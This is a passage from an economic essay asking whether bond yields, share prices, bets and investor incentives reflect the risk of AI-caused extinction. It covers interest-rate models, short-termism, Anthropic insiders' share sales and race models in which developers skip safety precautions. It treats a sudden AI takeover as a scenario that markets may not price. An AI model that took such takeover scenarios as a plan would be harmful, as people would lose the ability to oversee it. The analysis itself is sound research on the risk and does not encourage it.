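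Cowen also argues, in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), that people who predict extinction with no earlier fall in share prices must expect to persuade no more investors, however much evidence arrives, and that this should make them doubt their own case. But a persuaded investor may still not sell. A fund manager who bets on extinction will be dead if the bet is right, and will look foolish and may lose their job if it is wrong. I think Cowen's argument works against people who expect years of obvious warning signs. It has little force against those who expect a boom followed by a sudden takeover, because owning AI shares is a sensible way to act on that belief.

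### A bet that pays the pessimist first

Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the danger, avoided the payout problem by making a bet that paid Yudkowsky in advance. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid him $100 immediately, which he could use before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

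Doubling in 13 years is a real return of 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan treated the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. If he could have earned 2 percent elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129, so he expects to come out ahead if he thinks his chance of getting the $200 is above 65 percent. If Yudkowsky values a dollar today as much as a dollar in 2030, he expects to come out ahead when he puts the chance of doom above 50 percent.

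The bet is weaker evidence of what either of them believes than this suggests. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The economist Scott Sumner pointed out that, apart from the publicity, it was just a loan. Anyone with savings would do better to spend those, because spending $100 that earns 2 percent leaves a person $129 poorer in 2030, whereas taking Caplan's money costs $200. The bet makes financial sense only for a pessimist who has run out of savings and can't borrow more cheaply.

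The pessimist is also a poor credit risk. If the lender asks for a house as security, the pessimist must own one, and could have sold it and spent the money instead of borrowing. Without security, the pessimist has every reason to have nothing left by 2030. One of Caplan's readers raised this problem, and another thought the bet would most likely fail because the two men would forget to settle it. The wait is also far too long for a professional investor whose clients check the results every quarter.

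Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colbourn, in 2026. Under the terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026), Caplan pays Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That is a real return of over 19 percent a year, several times what the US government was paying, but the sum is tiny. People stake much more when they expect to be alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. At those stakes, MacAskill's side needs a 20 percent chance of winning to break even. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) says that his side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033.

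Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish show how strong the incentive to borrow could be. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year, and you can borrow $10 at no interest. On average you will repay only $5. You would gain from borrowing at any interest rate below 100 percent. Most people can't borrow much without collateral, but they can save less. If enough of them did, lenders would have less money to offer and interest rates would rise.

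### How extinction risk would raise interest rates

This is the basis of the best-developed method for finding extinction risk in market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from an equation that appears in some form throughout modern macroeconomics. With the chance of extinction written separately, it is

r = δ + σg + x

The real interest rate is r. Impatience, δ, is how much more people value spending now than in a year. The growth rate of consumption is g. Risk aversion, σ, is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to people when they become 1 percent richer. The annual chance of extinction is x.

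A saver with impatience of 1 percent who lends $100 for a year wants $101 back. If incomes are growing by 1.8 percent and σ is 1, next year's dollars will matter about 1.8 percent less, so the saver wants roughly $102.80. If there is also a 1 percent chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money, the saver needs $102.80 divided by 0.99, or about $103.80. The 1 percent chance of extinction therefore raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point, from 2.8 to 3.8 percent.

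At a rate of 2.8 percent, a bond that promises $100 after inflation in 30 years is worth about $44. A 1 percent annual risk that nobody survives lowers that to about $32, because it leaves only a 74 percent chance that anyone will be alive to collect. Savers push the price down when they spend their money instead of buying the bond, and they don't have to be alive in 30 years to benefit from spending it.

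People who fear a disaster they could survive, such as a depression or a war, save more and prefer safe government bonds, which will still pay when everything else has collapsed. Fear of an engineered pandemic that kills millions could therefore lower real interest rates, while fear of one that kills everybody would raise them.

### What the model showed in 2022

Chow and colleagues first published their argument as an essay around the end of 2022. In their model, "transformative" AI either raises economic growth to 30 percent a year or causes human extinction, and they gave extinction a 15 percent chance. They took the arrival date from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which amount to a 45 percent chance by 2043, and then tried other dates.

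| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In the model, the interest rate was 2.8 percent without transformative AI and 5.9 percent under Cotra's forecasts. The actual US rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or the market had made an enormous mistake. A three-point correction would have moved at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

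The paper's most important result about catastrophe may be one that gets only a brief mention. In its model, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0 to 100 percent moved the interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. After ten years of 30 percent growth, people would be about 14 times as rich, and with σ equal to 1 an extra dollar would matter to them about a fourteenth as much. A saver therefore has almost as little reason to put money aside for that future as for one in which everyone is dead. A high interest rate would suggest that investors expected something extraordinary, but would reveal little about whether they expected rapid growth or extinction.

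The theory has more direct evidence for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, whose yields measure real interest rates directly, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries gave similar results. The researchers found almost nothing they could test about extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond investors have ever demanded higher yields because of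 extinction risk.

### Interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot since then. In early December 2026, the US government was paying 2.95 percent above inflation on ten-year inflation-linked bonds, up from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) that the 30-year rate passed 3 percent in August, close to its highest since 2008, while investors' inflation expectations held steady at about 2.4 percent.

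If AI explained the whole rise of roughly 1.4 points in the 30-year rate, Chow and colleagues' model would imply a little over a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. If fear of extinction alone explained it, investors would be allowing for an extra 1.4 percent chance of extinction every year, or about one in three over 30 years. I doubt either reading is right, because several other explanations are more ordinary.

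One explanation for rising bond yields is that borrowers are competing for money. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. By mid-August, large technology companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and the US budget deficit was heading for about $1.9 trillion. In this account, AI raises interest rates only because data centers are expensive.

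In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks blames the deficit for high yields, arguing from US data on saving and investment that government borrowing is unusually large by past standards and corporate borrowing is not. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks 2026) uses a sell-off in AI shares in early November as a rough test. Investors were worried about tighter rules for data centers, yet long-term yields barely moved. One week is not much evidence, but it also counts slightly against the idea that hopes or fears about transformative AI are holding yields up, since news that might slow AI down should then have lowered them.

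*Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) offers a more cheerful explanation. American incomes and spending were growing by about 7 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and Klein thinks bond traders are becoming confident that decades of weak growth are over. This explanation fits the growth term in the equation and doesn't require a 30 percent boom.

All these influences make a small extinction risk very hard to detect in real interest rates. The ten-year real rate rose from 2.63 to 2.92 percent between November 6 and November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026), and nobody would conclude from this that the annual chance of extinction had risen by 0.29 percentage points.

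### What happens when a new model comes out

One way around this is to look at how interest rates move when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To allow for chance, they compared the results with those from randomly chosen dates in the same years.

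Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Removing any one, two or three releases did not change the pattern. Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate releases that made general AI look closer from those that made it look further off. The drop came mainly around the releases that made it look closer.

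This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would expect, because faster progress should make both a boom and an extinction seem nearer. In a simple version of the standard model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here could be extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. I doubt that the second number reflects relief that new models turned out to be safe. If the effects of all 30 releases lasted and added up, the annual chance would have fallen by almost three percentage points in three years. Investors would have had to start out believing it was at least that high, which I find hard to believe.

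Bond yields could also fall for reasons unrelated to extinction. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth from AI would make it easier for the US government to pay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi mention that AI may also enrich wealthy people who save much of what they earn, or lower the expected incomes of the households that buy safe bonds.

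The result may also depend on which models one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a similar fall in yields around releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, but a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two effects roughly cancelled out when combined. Bond investors seem to react to news about AI, but nobody has shown that they are reacting to its danger.

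### Two more reasons to distrust the interest rate

Growth may not affect interest rates in the way the equation assumes. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, carried an objection from the writer Nicholas Decker that growth can mean better goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI produced wonderful new goods at today's prices, a dollar would bring more pleasure in the future than it does now. People would then save more, and interest rates could fall. The objection doesn't change the extinction term, but it makes the interest rate harder to interpret. If rising fear of extinction pushed the rate up as much as the hope of better goods pushed it down, an observer would see no change.

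Interest rates could also rise sharply even if nobody feared extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a model in which AI eventually does all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labor depends on how much capital it owns when transformative AI arrives. In the main version, a household with 10 percent more capital than another gets 10 percent more of the AI labor. Households therefore try to build up capital beforehand, and they want a high interest rate for lending money they could have used to own capital.

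One-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent in this model, compared with about 3 percent without the competition for wealth. The ordinary return on capital falls because households have accumulated so much capital. Maresca leaves extinction out of the model. Actual rates are far below 10 percent, which suggests that most households are not yet competing for wealth in this way, and Maresca accepts that the model's forecasts probably differ from the average household's beliefs.

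### A mistake that nobody is paid to correct

Chow and colleagues advised readers who disagreed with the market to bet on higher interest rates. In their example, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value if rates rose by three percentage points, and a trader who had sold it short would make a large profit. But the trader needs other investors to become frightened first, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market might never get the chance to correct itself if an AI takeover happened overnight.

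The few well-informed traders who normally correct a wrong price do so only if they expect to profit from it. When they don't expect to profit, the interest rate depends on how much ordinary savers and large institutions want to save. A pension fund that owes money to retirees in 2050 will keep buying long-term bonds, and its managers would struggle to justify stopping on the grounds that the retirees might not be alive by then.

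Suppose investors with 5 percent of the world's wealth put the annual chance of extinction at 10 percent and everyone else put it at zero. As a crude approximation, the real interest rate reflects the average belief weighted by wealth, so it would rise by half a percentage point. Those investors might have excellent reasons for their view, but that wouldn't raise the rate any further. A low real interest rate is therefore decent evidence that the people who hold most of the world's wealth don't expect extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely.

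### The same premium for every company

Even if every investor agreed on the chance of extinction and all prices reflected it, AI companies would face little extra pressure. Suppose an AI company and a supermarket chain are each expected to pay $10 per share every year, and investors require a 10 percent return. The AI company then starts a project that raises its payment to $12 but creates a 1 percent chance of extinction each year.

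| | Required return, both companies | AI company's share | Supermarket's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| With the project | 11% | $109 | $91 |

The project raises the required return by one percentage point at both companies, because a catastrophe would kill the shareholders of both. The AI company can still raise money as cheaply as the supermarket, and its share price has gone up because the extra profit belongs to its own shareholders. An investor who disapproved could sell the AI shares and buy the supermarket's, but would be no safer.

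The formula for asset prices leads to the same conclusion. Let a and b be what investors would pay for two payments due on the same date if humanity were certain to survive until then. With a chance x of extinction before that date, the ratio of their prices is

(1 − x)a / (1 − x)b = a / b

and the chance of extinction cancels out. Andrews and Farboodi use this result as a test: if the ratio changes after some piece of news, a change in the chance of extinction can't be the reason. The same property prevents the market from singling out the company that creates the danger.

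The AI company's owners have some reason to hold back. Because they risk losing their own company, they gain from the project only if it raises their payment above $11. But this loss is still limited to the value of their own shares. It doesn't include either the $9 that each supermarket share has lost or everybody's lives.

Extinction risk can change relative prices when companies pay out at different times. A 1 percent annual risk takes about 5 percent off the value of a payment due in five years and 33 percent off one due in 40. A young AI company whose profits lie far in the future would therefore lose a larger share of its value than an established supermarket, and so would a forestry company that had just planted slow-growing trees.

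## Do investors look far enough ahead to count a rare disaster?

Investors would survive most AI disasters, so shareholders have a selfish reason to price in the danger to their own money. Critics often blame "short-termism" when they doubt that shareholders will do this, but the term covers two separate problems. Impatient investors and managers put too little weight on losses far in the future. Even a patient investor who studies past returns may overlook the risk of a rare loss, because such losses seldom appear in those returns.

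Impatience can greatly reduce what a company will spend to prevent a distant loss. In a survey published in 1995, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that big American companies wanted an average return of 12.2 percent a year after inflation before they would approve a project, well above what their investors were earning. At that rate, a company should spend at most $10 million today to avoid a $100 million loss in 20 years. At 7 percent, it should spend up to $26 million. An AI company faces a similar choice over safety research that takes a decade to pay off.

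How far ahead investors look matters much less when the danger already exists. If a company has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster this year, even an investor who plans to sell next December should allow for that risk, though it is hard to notice.

### The fund that avoids the risk

Suppose AI shares return 10 percent in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that destroys 80 percent of their value. Their average return is 8.2 percent. If other shares return a steady 9 percent, a fund manager who knows the odds can do better, on average, by avoiding AI shares. But the manager will probably look wrong for a long time, because AI shares will return more each year until a disaster happens.

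| Years | Chance of no disaster | $100 in AI shares, if no disaster | $100 in other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | $133 | $130 |
| 10 | 82% | $259 | $237 |
| 35 | 49% | $2,810 | $2,041 |

A manager who avoids AI shares and whose clients review results after three years has a 94 percent chance of trailing rivals who bought them. Even over a 35-year career, there is about an even chance that the disaster never happens.

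Clients can learn almost nothing from three years without a disaster. Someone who began by thinking it 50 percent likely that there was a 2 percent annual risk should still think it about 48.5 percent likely. Ruling out that risk by the usual statistical standard would take nearly 150 years without a disaster. But many clients move their money to the funds that have done best lately, so cautious managers who avoided AI shares lose business. Managers who bought the shares are safer in their jobs even if the disaster comes, because most of their rivals will have lost money too. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally.

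### Why informed traders give up

In theory, a few traders who know the true odds could correct the price by selling the shares short, but *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why they might not. A small number of specialists do most of this trading, using other people's money. Their clients can't tell whether a losing trade was a mistake or a good idea that needs more time, so they judge the trader by recent results.

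Suppose a hedge fund manages $100 million and sells $50 million of AI shares short. The shares then rise by 40 percent, which costs the fund $20 million, and worried clients withdraw another $40 million. The fund now has $40 million to support a bet that has grown to $70 million. It will probably have to buy back some of the shares, which pushes their price up further. If the shares were overpriced before, they are more overpriced now, yet the fund is betting less against them. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that informed trading can fail when prices are furthest from their true value.

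Their model favors the trader by assuming that everyone learns the true value at a known date, so anyone who can hold on until then gets paid. A disaster with a 2 percent annual chance has no such date, and the average wait is 50 years. Traders do much better on questions the market settles quickly. For example, anyone who sold Anthropic short at its opening price of $111.50 could have bought the shares back for 27 percent less by the close on November 24, three trading days later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

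Some traders can wait longer than others. In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar model traders who arrange stable funding before they start, and find that some keep their funding even when the market has little information. They also predict that these traders recover more strongly after bad results. This weakens the objection that traders can't wait long enough, at least for a mispricing that lasts two or three years, but few clients would agree to leave their money in a losing trade for 50 years.

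### How managers become short-sighted in an efficient market

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that managers can neglect the future even when investors are rational and not fooled.

In Stein's model, investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping a worthwhile investment, and investors can't see them do it. Investors expect this, so they assume earnings are inflated by a certain amount and subtract it. If a manager stopped inflating earnings, investors would still subtract that amount and undervalue the company. Managers therefore keep skipping worthwhile investments, and their companies are worth less than they could be.

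The amount of padding depends on this condition:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

The left-hand side is how much the company gives up next year for the last dollar it adds to earnings this year. Shareholders require a return of r, managers sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price, and α measures how strongly this year's earnings affect investors' forecasts. Suppose r is 10 percent. If managers never sell, π is zero and they give up at most $1.10 next year for a dollar now, which is the right amount for shareholders. If they sell a tenth of their shares and α is 0.2, they will give up as much as $1.47, so they would turn down an investment that returned 40 percent if investors couldn't see it.

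Managers may care about today's share price even if they don't plan to sell. In Stein's model, this can happen because a takeover could force them to give up their shares at the current price, or because the company needs to sell new shares to raise money. Anthropic's managers have little to fear from a takeover. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters through a single share that carries no right to profits, so they can sell their other stock without losing control. The company also raised about $79 billion by selling new shares in November, which should let it ignore the market for a while. OpenAI is still looking for money, so it has less freedom to ignore the market.

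Safety depends most on which investments investors can't see. Stein expects managers to protect spending that is easy to identify in the accounts, such as a new factory, and to cut spending that looks like an ordinary cost. A data center is easy to identify, but an extra month of testing before a release mostly shows up as lower revenue, which an outsider can't easily tell from weak demand.

Young companies may feel less of this pressure, because their current earnings are a weak predictor of their future earnings, which makes α small. Stein reports a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic is close to that point, with costs of $17.5 billion and revenue of about $17 billion in its latest quarter.

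Investors may also watch sales growth instead of earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) study how companies choose between growth and profit margins when the stock market can shift its emphasis from one to the other. Anthropic's investors seem to emphasize growth. Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, reports that growth was the main question for some investors because quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144 to 47 percent. If investors forecast from growth, managers have a reason to bring sales forward, for example by releasing a model before finishing its tests.

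### What happens at real companies

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 senior finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if this somewhat reduced the company's value. Separately, 78 percent said they would give up value for smoother earnings, though most of them would give up only a little. The answers are hypothetical, and finance executives may think about earnings more than their colleagues do. Still, the spending most said they would cut includes maintenance, which often prevents accidents.

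The evidence on actual investment is less settled. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared public American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested 6.8 percent of their assets a year, compared with 3.7 percent for the public ones. Public companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. But Naomi Feldman and colleagues later found, using US tax returns, that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. AI companies clearly aren't investing too little overall, so it is more useful to ask what kinds of spending they cut.

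Pollution is a closer comparison, because outsiders bear much of the harm. In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster used data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 and allowed for differences in industry, location and other company characteristics. They found that independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, but private companies with private equity owners were no cleaner than public ones. The second finding is evidence against blaming the stock market, since those companies have no daily share price to worry about. Owners who mainly want a financial return may tolerate more pollution than owners, such as families, who also care about their reputation where they live. If so, staying private would do little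 to make a developer such as OpenAI more careful, because professional investors supply much of its money.

The study also found that public companies with more mutual fund ownership emitted less greenhouse gas. The funds may have restrained these companies, or may have preferred to invest in cleaner ones. Greenhouse gas emissions happen every day and are fairly easy to measure, so the results are weak evidence of whether investors notice the risk of a rare disaster.

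Other scholars think the complaint about short-termism is exaggerated. Steven Kaplan pointed out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics had been making it for more than 35 years. If they had been right, American companies' profits should have suffered by then, but they were near record highs. Venture capital funds, which buy into young companies long before they make profits, should also have earned spectacular returns from the good projects that impatient investors had left behind, but mostly they hadn't.

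In *Missing the Target* (2022), Mark Roe similarly argues that research spending has risen in the United States, and that investment in factories and equipment has been weak even in countries where stock markets have less influence. He also thinks people confuse short-termism with selfishness. A company may plan decades ahead and still pollute, because others bear the damage.

Kaplan's evidence is persuasive about harm companies do to their own future profits, but it can't show whether they neglect harm to strangers, because profits would look healthy either way. Thirty-five years of good profits also can't rule out a rare disaster.

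### Investors who pay for profits decades away

The prices investors pay for AI companies are the best reason to doubt that they are short-sighted about AI. In late November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year, while making an operating loss. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year and expect no payments for five years, a company with that valuation would have to pay its owners about $240 billion every year after that, indefinitely, to justify it. That is more than six times Anthropic's recent annual sales. Even if the price is wrong, investors who pay it are considering what the company could earn in the 2030s.

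Investors don't have to keep their shares until a long-term project pays off. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a good long-term project can raise the share price at once, so even an investor who sells next month can benefit.

This foresight should also make owners care more about their company's survival. Under the same assumptions, a 2 percent annual chance of a disaster that destroyed the company would cut its value by about 26 percent, or nearly $400 billion, giving it a strong financial reason to remove the danger if it could. But investors will apply that discount only if they believe the risk is that high. Rising sales give them some evidence of large future profits, while years without a disaster look much the same whether the risk is 2 percent or zero. An investor who plans to sell next month mainly needs to guess what the next buyer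 will believe.

When the harm falls on other people, investors looking further ahead can make matters worse. Suppose a project will earn an AI company $10 billion a year starting in ten years, and will do $20 billion of damage a year to strangers over the same period. The table shows how the project changes the company's value if investors require a 10 percent annual return.

| Share of the damage the company must pay | Investors look five years ahead | Investors look ahead indefinitely |
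|---|---|---|
| None | No change | +$42 billion |
| Half | No change | No change |
| All | No change | −$42 billion |

Investors with a five-year horizon ignore the project. Those who look ahead indefinitely reward it if the company pays for none of the damage and punish it if the company pays for all of it. Making investors more patient is therefore a good safety policy only if courts or regulators will make the company pay for most of the harm. Otherwise, more patient investors have more reason to fund a dangerous project whose profits are a long way off.

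### How soon the people inside can sell

The people who make the most important decisions may soon be free to sell their own shares. Lock-up agreements barred early holders of Zhipu and MiniMax from selling for six months, but Anthropic's insiders can start sooner.

Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, which was about 1.4 percent of Dario Amodei's holding. Other insiders, including employees, could sell up to 10 percent of their locked-up shares when trading opened. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that about 1.6 billion shares, including some held by early investors, will have become free to sell by February 2, 2027. Novaknown reports that larger holders can start by selling 1.8 percent of their shares on December 15. Employees can sell another 35 percent after the company's annual results,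 and the remaining restrictions end in stages over the following year. Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) reports that the founders can sell up to 29 percent of their holdings after first-quarter results.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity when the company went public, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If the annual chance of disaster is 2 percent, an employee who sells at every opportunity over 18 months has a 97 percent chance of finishing before a disaster occurs.

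Stein's condition gives a rough idea of how selling could affect decisions. The table shows the most a manager would give up next year to add $1 to this year's earnings, assuming a 10 percent required return.

| Fraction of shares sold | Earnings say little about the future (α = 0.05) | Earnings say more (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 1.4%, as in the founders' November sale | $1.12 | $1.15 |
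| 10%, the first-day limit for other insiders | $1.28 | $1.47 |
| 29%, the founders' next limit | $1.77 | $2.45 |

The founders' sales so far should hardly have affected their judgment. Each still holds about 237 million shares, worth around $19 billion in late November. A 2 percent annual chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of $380 million a year, more than each founder made from selling shares in November. This effect could become much stronger in 2027 if they choose to sell everything they are allowed to.

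New awards also keep insiders exposed. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once the unit vests, which usually requires staying at the company. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that units granted to Dario and Daniela Amodei in 2026 vest every quarter over several years, provided they remain at Anthropic. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, someone with four years of vesting ahead has about an 8 percent chance of seeing one before the last shares arrive. That is a better incentive than a quick sale, but once the employee sells a quarter's shares, the proceeds are safe from a later disaster.

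Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a far longer horizon. Before the June listing, the company granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both require SpaceX to reach certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space. Musk would be very unlikely to earn either award by inflating one quarter's earnings. But even an award that may take decades to earn gives Musk little financial reason to prevent harm that SpaceX would not have to pay for.

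## Does competition between AI companies reward risk in their share prices?

An AI company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival. Its shareholders bear that loss, but most of the benefit of the testing goes to strangers whom the model might have harmed. Competition could therefore lead investors to pay more for shares in a careless company than in a careful one, even if they fully understood the danger.

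### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

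Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But one of n equal teams would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

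s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum skill of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

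More rivals make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Information also adds danger, because when everyone can see who is ahead, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If two teams are nearly level at the front, the winner takes almost none. With five teams, halving the enmity cuts the three chances of disaster substantially, to 20, 44 and 45 percent.

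Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats several rivals. With a maximum skill of 6 and an enmity of one half, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everybody's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own.

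An investor who owns shares in only one developer, and expects them to be worth little if a rival wins, has an enmity close to 1. Owning shares in all the rivals would bring it closer to 0. AI developers also know a lot about each other, because they publish test scores and can try each other's models, and those listed on a stock market also report quarterly sales. Disclosure rules could have the drawback of adding to this knowledge, although the kind of accident reports Strauss and colleagues want would reveal less about who is ahead.

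The percentages are not forecasts, because the model describes a simplified race with a single finish and no customers, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that comes second can still make a lot of money.

### What skipping precautions adds to a company's value

To put the same trade-off in dollars, suppose two AI companies, each worth $1.5 trillion, are competing for a market that will add $4 trillion to the winner's value. If one skips its precautions, its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points, which is worth $400 billion on average. Its chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the company's entire value rises by 2 points, which costs its owners $30 billion on average. The owners gain $370 billion on average, so the shares should rise by about a quarter.

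| Effect on one company's value | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes precautions | No change | −$400 billion |
| Company skips them | +$370 billion | −$30 billion |

The company's owners are $370 billion better off if it skips the precautions, whatever its rival does. If both companies skip them, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each is worth $30 billion less than if both had been careful.

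Society gains nothing from the race itself in this example, because the $400 billion comes from the rival's owners. If the disaster does $5 trillion of damage and the victims receive the whole company as compensation, they still lose $70 billion on average. One company's decision to skip precautions leaves the owners of both companies and the victims a combined $100 billion worse off on average.

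The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. The added chance of losing the company would have to reach almost 27 percentage points before the owners preferred to be careful. If the prize were only $400 billion, taking the risk would still leave them $10 billion ahead on average. If the disaster were one the company could pay for, with a legal bill of $25 billion, the extra 2 points of risk would have an expected cost to them of only $500 million. If the disaster were extinction, that expected cost would be $30 billion, the same as for the $5 trillion disaster.

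Investors may not subtract even the $30 billion, since they usually can't see which tests a company skipped. Stein's argument about hidden investment is stronger here, because a company that hurries might win the whole market rather than report a slightly better quarter.

### One careful company among several

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident this year. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6 percent. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the combined chance falls to 7.8 percent, an improvement that leaves most of the danger in place.

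The improvement can also disappear if customers move to less careful companies. If the developer that stops was already the safest, with a 1 percent risk, and its four rivals grow so much that their risks rise from 2 to 2.25 percent each, the combined risk stays at 8.7 percent. The problem is worse for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model that will provide it. A refusal by one developer achieves little if four others would help.

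Anthropic used this reasoning when it dropped a well-known safety promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version took effect on February 24, 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

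An announcement by Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

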